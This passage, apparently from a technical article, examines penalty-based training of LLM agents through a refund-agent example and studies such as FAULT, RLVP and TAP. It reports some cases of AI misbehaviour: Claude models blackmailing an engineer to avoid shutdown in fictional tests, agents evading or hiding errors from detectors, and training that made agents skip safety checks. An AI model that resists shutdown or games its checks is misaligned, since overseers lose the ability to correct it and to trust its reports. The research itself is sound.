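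Better selection can still be useful, especially if a person handles the requests the agent declines. Even avoidance alone can help when errors are expensive. With the shop's earlier figures of £4 saved by each correct refund and £80 lost on each wrong one, the original agent loses £1,024 on 100 requests. The agent that only avoids requests loses £512, but it isn't the more careful agent the shop may have wanted.

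The right way to count attempts depends on the error. For a payment to the wrong customer, the count is the number of requests in which the agent pays someone, and for a skipped identity check, the number in which it opens an account. Counting requests is safer than counting tool calls, because an agent can inflate the number of calls by making unnecessary ones. For Composer, the useful count was how often it edited code.

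Results from FAULT show why the second count matters. On ALFWorld, Zhu and colleagues found that the share of successful attempts that received a penalty fell from 80.5% in the first 20 updates to 52.2% in the last 20. Over the same period, the share of groups in which all eight attempts succeeded rose from 11.6% to 70.3%, so the agent clearly wasn't avoiding penalties by giving up on tasks. Without the success figures, the fall in penalties could have meant that the agent was attempting less or hiding its errors better. Even with them, the diagnoser may still have missed some errors.

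### Checking for errors that the detector misses

The refund table assumes that the developer knows the true number of wrong refunds. If the count comes from the detector used in training, the row for correction could describe an agent that still pays the wrong customer 16 times, with the detector catching only 4 of them. The agent would attempt as many refunds as before and its measured error rate would fall to 5%, just as if it had improved.

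The developer therefore needs a count of errors that doesn't depend on that detector. Customers' complaints and the shop's accounts provide one for wrong payments. To count invented promises, people could read a random sample of replies, including those the detector passed.

A separate measure of quality also helps to tell avoidance from improvement. On the counselling benchmark, which scores conversations from 1 to 6, Baldo and colleagues' model averaged 3.84 towards the end of training with evolving penalties and 3.39 without them. The model that judged the conversations had also written the penalties, so it might have favoured replies that followed its own rules. When Baldo and colleagues had two other models score the same conversations, the gaps were 0.46 and 0.64, compared with the original 0.45.

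### Do penalties change behaviour they don't cover?

Even if an agent really stops making the penalized errors, it may not become more careful in general. For example, it might learn to check a customer's identity before every refund but still change a delivery address without checking.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's work on more serious misbehaviour. Some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first generated thousands of situations much like those in the tests and trained a model on the responses in which it behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

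But training on test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common overall. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training, though the two models also differ in other ways.

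Kutasov and colleagues found that a different kind of training carried over better. They trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the tests as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like situations, and it did better in the audits.

Most of these experiments used supervised training on good examples rather than penalties, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same situations in reinforcement learning. They also think it is reasonable to train directly on a narrow problem. A malformed tool call is probably narrow, but skipping an identity check may not be if the agent does it because it treats security rules as optional.

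The counselling experiment also suggests that penalties can have narrow effects. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With evolving penalties, it grew the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it. The first to mention the word came at update 47, after five penalties for other habits. Those five evidently hadn't taught the model to avoid empty phrases in general.

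A developer can test for this by leaving some related errors unpenalized. For the refund agent, training could penalize skipped identity checks before refunds but not before address changes, and the developer could then measure how often the agent skips each. If the agent starts checking before address changes too, it has probably learned something general about identity. If it checks only before refunds, the developer could also penalize skipped checks before address changes, but would then need another unpenalized case, such as closing an account, to test whether the wider training carried over.

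## Whether reliability improved: the evidence and how to test it

An agent can complete more tasks without becoming more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides reliability into four parts, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness: whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request
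- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right
- safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

In tests of 15 models released over two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability.

### Measuring consistency and harm

Two refund agents can each succeed 80% of the time but fail in different ways. One always handles the same 80% of requests correctly and always fails on the rest. The other has an 80% chance of success on every request. A shop can learn which requests to keep away from the first agent, but it can't do that with the second.

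Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80% of requests and always fails on the rest, while a second has an 80% chance of success on every request. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability $p$, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures consistency as $(2p-1)^2$ and averages this over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. Another measure is how often the agent succeeds on all of several attempts at the same request. With eight attempts, the first agent does so on 80% of requests and the second on 17%. Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at Tau-Bench's retail tasks, but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks.

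The safety score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.0. If the agent breaks several rules in one attempt, only the most severe violation counts.

For example, the refund agent might break a rule in 10 of 100 attempts, with six low-severity violations, three medium and one high. The average severity is 0.4, so the score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. Another agent that breaks a rule in only four of 100 attempts also scores 0.96 if all four are high-severity violations, although the first agent had only one. A developer therefore needs the number of violations at each level as well as the score.

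The paper's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. If an agent scores 0.80 on the other three measures and does serious harm in 1% of attempts, its safety score is 0.99, and including safety would raise its overall score to about 0.85. The paper treats safety as a separate constraint so that a good average can't offset a decline in safety.

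An agent that refuses every request would score 1 on both consistency and safety, but refusing is sometimes right. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. They also argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the refund agent, the developer should decide before testing which refusals are justified, because otherwise avoidance could be counted as reliability.

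### FAULT's task results

Zhu and colleagues mainly measured task success. The fairest comparison is with GRPO and GiGPO agents that received no diagnostic penalty but started from the same checkpoint as FAULT's agent, which had already been trained to diagnose errors. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to buy a product that matches a request, and the score includes credit for partial matches.

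| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | WebShop exact purchases | Search-based questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 71.5% | 43.8% |
| GiGPO, same start | 80.6% | 83.5 | 68.0% | 46.5% |
| GRPO, same start | 71.6% | 82.2 | 66.4% | 45.7% |
| SEED, its own start | 84.3% | 86.2 | 74.2% | 44.4% |
| GRPO, original model | 49.3% | 67.8 | 55.1% | 39.7% |

On ALFWorld, the agent trained with FAULT solved about 14 more of the 134 test tasks than the agent trained with GiGPO from the same starting point. It did better on five of the six kinds of household task and equally well on the sixth. Treating the tasks as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 19 percentage points for the difference, so the choice of test tasks probably doesn't explain it. But the interval doesn't account for random variation between training runs, and each method had only one run.

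The starting checkpoint also made a large difference. Starting from a checkpoint that had learned to diagnose errors raised GRPO's success rate from 49.3% to 71.6%, more than half of the gap between ordinary GRPO and FAULT. Anyone comparing FAULT only with ordinary GRPO would wrongly attribute that gain to the penalties.

The WebShop results are harder to interpret because only FAULT trained on the graded score. On exact purchases, FAULT beat GiGPO by only 9 of 256 episodes, a gap that chance could easily explain, and SEED did better than both.

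On search-based questions, FAULT did worse than both controls that started from the same checkpoint, though it did better than GRPO from the original model. That checkpoint had learned more than diagnosis, because its supervised training included successful searches by a larger model. From there, reinforcement learning with penalties produced a weaker agent than reinforcement learning without them.

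Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties on individual steps help more in longer tasks. FAULT beat GiGPO by 10.4 points on ALFWorld (up to 30 steps) and 5.0 on WebShop (up to 15), but trailed it by 2.7 on search-based questions (up to 4). In a very short episode, the outcome reward already comes soon after the mistake. Their suggestion is plausible, but the three benchmarks differ in many ways besides length, and FAULT used a different kind of error score and a different normalization for the search-based questions.

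With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, FAULT solved 68.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 65.7% for SEED, 43.3% for GRPO and 41.8% for GiGPO. Its WebShop score was 87.5, compared with 86.8 for SEED, 78.8 for GiGPO and 66.5 for GRPO. On search-based questions, it tied with SEED at 38.9%, ahead of GRPO at 35.6% and GiGPO at 33.8%. Zhu and colleagues report no controls at this size that start from the same checkpoint as FAULT, so these results don't separate the effect of the penalties from that of learning to diagnose.

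### Did the severity weights contribute?

The variants of FAULT provide little evidence on whether reliability improved. The agent that kept its initial severity weights solved only two fewer ALFWorld tasks than the full method (89.6%).

The earlier design that spread a penalty over the whole episode reached 77.6%. It solved eight more tasks than GRPO did from the same starting point, but four fewer than GiGPO. On two-object tasks, it solved 7 of 17, the same as GRPO, while the full method solved 15. Like the constant-strength run, these variants changed several things at once. None of them gave every error the same weight, which is the comparison needed to show whether weighting errors by severity helps.

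Differences between runs can also be large. In a separate experiment on how much diagnosed data to start from, an agent trained from the same number of attempts as the main agent solved 82.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with the main agent's 91.0%. Zhu and colleagues used an earlier evaluation for that experiment, drawing 134 test tasks at random with repeats, and other settings may have differed too. Still, the 8.9-point gap is almost as large as FAULT's lead over GiGPO.

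### Did the agent make fewer errors?

The behaviour of the ALFWorld agents is some evidence that FAULT reduced errors. Zhu and colleagues used fixed rules to count two kinds of wasted step: invalid actions, which the environment can't interpret, and valid commands that have no effect.

| Method | Steps with no effect, start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| FAULT | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, same start | 2.6% | 3.8% |
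| SEED | 2.6% | 4.8% |

Invalid actions fell under all three methods, which used the same small penalty for them. That penalty doesn't cover valid commands that have no effect, so the table's difference in those commands is more informative. FAULT also put 3.7 times as much of its penalty on steps with such commands as an even split would have, while GRPO and GiGPO put about half as much as an even split.

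Because episodes became shorter, the number of such steps per attempt fell even more than their share of all steps. Under FAULT, the number per attempt fell from about 0.8 to 0.2, based on approximate episode lengths.

The share of attempts containing search-state amnesia, the most heavily penalized error, also fell between updates 30 and 160, by 55% under FAULT and 34% under GRPO from the same starting point. This is weaker evidence than the results in the table because, unlike them, it depends on the agents' own diagnoses.

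Even the rule-based counts come from one run per method. They also partly overlap with the success results, since an agent that finds the right object quickly has fewer chances to waste steps. Most importantly, wasted steps in ALFWorld harm nobody, so reducing them makes the agent more efficient but doesn't show that a refund agent would make fewer serious mistakes.

The success rates don't measure consistency either. Zhu and colleagues tested each task three times but report only the average. The agent also always chose its most probable output, so the repeats show little about how it would behave with ordinary sampling.

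### When penalties reduced harm

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested penalties on actions that can cause damage. A program checks each action against fixed rules and penalizes violations at the step where they occur. The agent also receives the usual outcome reward.

A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on TerminalBench, where an agent works by running shell commands. The rules flag destructive actions, such as deleting a directory and its contents or dropping a database. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

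| | Outcome reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80% with penalties, and the results of individual runs with and without penalties didn't overlap. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so it wasn't avoiding work. Violations per productive action fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.05.

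However, both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment doesn't show how penalties affect a competent agent. The counts also rely on the same kind of rule used in training, so an agent that used a destructive command the rules didn't cover would appear safe. The results support penalizing harmful actions, but they don't show whether severity weights help, because the method as described applies the same penalty to every violation.

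Li and Shi also trained agents on simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as verifying a precondition before acting. Agents trained with outcome rewards alone broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the full method, nearly every episode was free of violations and success stayed high. But besides penalizing violations, the full method rewards the agent for following each rule, shows it a few correct examples at the start and fades the extra rewards later. Without those rewards and examples, the penalty didn't reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules. With a penalty and no outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run.

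### When training with penalties increased harm

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, found the opposite. They built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 tasks in which an ordinary request hides a hazard in about 12% of episodes. For example, a name may look like a test system but point to the live one. Acting directly is quicker and usually works, while checking first reduces the reward somewhat but reveals the hazard if there is one.

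The reward subtracts a penalty when the agent causes harm, but training with GRPO made all three models more dangerous. The table shows how often the models caused harm when a hazard was present.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, negative rewards × 4 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| GRPO, negative rewards × 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
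| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

The first GRPO result follows largely from the experiment's design. Dong and colleagues kept only tasks in which acting directly earned more on average than the best safe approach, so GRPO reinforced the behaviour that earned more. For two of the three models, the request also included an instruction to use as few tool calls as possible.

More surprisingly, multiplying the negative rewards by eight made so little difference. Dong and colleagues attribute this to GRPO dividing by the group's standard deviation.

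The refund agent shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct payment earns 1 without an identity check and 0.85 with one, while a payment to the wrong customer earns −5.5. If one in 32 unchecked payments goes to the wrong customer, not checking earns about 0.80 on average, so checking is better. Suppose also that the agent checks in two attempts out of each group of 32.

| Group | Advantage of checking | Advantage of a correct unchecked payment | Advantage of the wrong payment |
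|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong payment | −3.87 | +0.26 | – |
| One wrong payment | +0.06 | +0.19 | −5.57 |

In a group without a wrong payment, attempts differ only in the reward lost by checking, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies that difference. When a group does contain a wrong payment, the standard deviation is larger, and dividing by it almost erases the benefit of checking. About 39% of groups contain no wrong payment, which is enough for training to discourage checking overall. A larger penalty for wrong payments hardly changes these numbers.

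Dong and colleagues propose a remedy, TAP, that keeps the division but gives much more weight to the worst attempts in each group. It reduced harm for all three models, and they still completed at least 94% of the tasks that contained no hazard. But agents trained with TAP caused harm in more than half of the episodes with a hazard, and most of the results come from single runs. Dong and colleagues conclude that the objective should change instead of the penalty. Their comparison doesn't fully establish this, because they didn't test a larger fixed penalty without the division.

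They also measured how often harm occurs at least once in 16 attempts at the same request, with hazards appearing at their normal rate. For Qwen3-8B, this rose from 81.2% before training to 87.0% after GRPO. Repeated tests matter even for much safer agents, because an agent that pays the wrong customer in 1% of attempts has about a 15% chance of doing so at least once in 16.

Li and Shi penalize an action every time it occurs, whether or not it causes damage, whereas Dong and colleagues penalize the damage itself, which follows only when a hazard happens to be present. The refund agent would therefore learn faster from a penalty on every skipped identity check than from a penalty on the occasional wrong payment, even if the wrong payment had a much larger weight. The developer could use both penalties, but a large weight on a rare error is unlikely to be enough by itself.

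### Four versions of the penalty

These studies do not establish whether weighting errors by severity works better than a flat penalty. To test this, a developer could train agents from the same checkpoint in four ways: with the outcome reward only, with a flat penalty, with severity weights, and with those weights assigned to the wrong errors.

The three penalties should have the same total at the start of training. Otherwise, a better result might come from penalizing more heavily rather than from grading errors by severity. Suppose that in 100 requests the untrained refund agent makes 60 malformed calls, skips 20 identity checks and pays the wrong customer 5 times. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the total penalty is 6 + 6 + 5 = 17. There are 85 errors, so a flat weight of 0.2 gives the same total. Shuffled weights need to be rescaled so that they also total 17.

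| Version | Malformed call | Skipped check | Wrong payment | Total per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 17 |
| Severity weights | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 17 |
| Shuffled (one example) | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 17 |

The shuffled version is needed because any unequal weights, even the wrong ones, can give different penalties to attempts with the same number of errors. Severity weights have to do better than shuffled ones to show that their order matters. Three different weights can be put in five wrong orders, and each training run could use a different one.

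The developer should keep these weights fixed throughout the run. Rescaling them as errors become rarer would increase the penalty for each remaining error in the most successful version. All four versions should run the detector, even if they don't penalize the errors it reports, and use the same rules for assigning penalties to steps. Training should subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, because dividing can cancel the differences between weights.

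### How many training runs

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, which change the order of tasks and the actions the agent samples. If the success rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs, five runs per version would usually be enough to detect a difference of 6 points. Detecting a difference of 1.4 points, such as the one between FAULT's refitted and initial weights, would take about 70 runs per version. With only five runs per version, a developer should treat small differences as unresolved.

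Harm can be easier to compare than success. In Li and Shi's experiment, penalties reduced violations by about 3 per episode, while the standard deviation between runs was about 0.6, so five runs were more than enough to detect the reduction. The difference between severity-weighted and flat penalties might be much smaller.

### What to measure

For each version, the developer should measure the success rate, how often the agent attempts a refund, and errors per attempted refund. The developer can then tell whether the agent is handling refunds better or just avoiding them. Each request should be run several times, with the sampling settings the agent will use in practice, so that the developer can also calculate the consistency score and the share of requests on which every run succeeds.

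A test of severity-weighted harm needs weights and a detector separate from those used in training. Reusing the training weights would favour the agent trained on them. The shop could weight each error by its cost in pounds, fixed before training, and report the number of errors of each kind alongside the total. The severity weights used in training penalize malformed calls half as heavily as the flat penalty does, so the agent trained on them may make more errors overall while causing less harm.

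Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, show how to check a detector during training, using chat models instead of agents. Two other judging models scored the responses but never affected the reward. The study tracked how many harmful responses the training judge confidently passed, both as a share of all harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful prompts.

A rise in the share of harmful responses that a judge misses doesn't necessarily mean that more harm is getting through. If a judge misses 2 of 20 harmful responses before training and 1 of 4 afterwards, the share it misses rises from 10% to 25%, but the amount of missed harm halves. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's probability as the reward, missed harm fell in all 11 runs according to the main independent judge, although the share missed rose in most of them. When they reduced the judge's verdict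 to pass or fail, missed harm grew in both runs.

A second judging model isn't enough, though, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. People who read a sample of late responses found 10 harmful ones that the training judge had passed with confidence. Other language models, including some of the most capable, caught at most one of the 10. So the shop would still need complaints, account records and human readers.

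The developer should also report how harm is distributed across episodes, because agents with nearly the same average reward can differ in how often they break a rule repeatedly. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compared such agents in a simulation with a rule against killing, though they were not language models. An agent trained with a fixed weight on violations killed twice in 12.1% of episodes and three or more times in another 1.7%. An agent trained to stay within a budget of one violation per episode killed twice in only 0.4% of episodes and never more than twice.

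Measuring rare errors takes many tests. If the refund agent makes no wrong payments in 1,000 requests, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The developer can add requests designed to provoke the mistake, such as ones involving two customers with the same name, but should report those results separately from the error rate on ordinary requests. Repeated attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the developer should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole requests rather than individual attempts, as Lee and colleagues do with prompts.

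There is especially little evidence on whether error penalties improve consistency. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) tests agents over eight repeated trials, but it rewards similar behaviour directly instead of penalizing errors. An agent could become more consistent by learning a dependable procedure or by making the same mistake every time. Developers should therefore report success and harm alongside consistency.

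### Testing again without the penalty

After measuring all four agents, the developer should continue training each one on the outcome reward alone, for at least as many updates as before, and repeat the measurements along the way. The agent that never had a penalty needs the same extra training to keep the comparison fair.

There is some reason to expect improvements to last. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents kept 84% of their safety gains after further training to be helpful. But those agents learned from preferences between responses, not from error penalties, and another model simulated their tools. They could also become more helpful without breaking a safety rule, whereas the refund agent succeeds more often when it skips the identity check.

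The test should therefore report each type of error separately after the penalty ends. If skipped checks return more slowly after training with severity weights than with flat or shuffled ones, that would be evidence that weighting by severity had a lasting effect.
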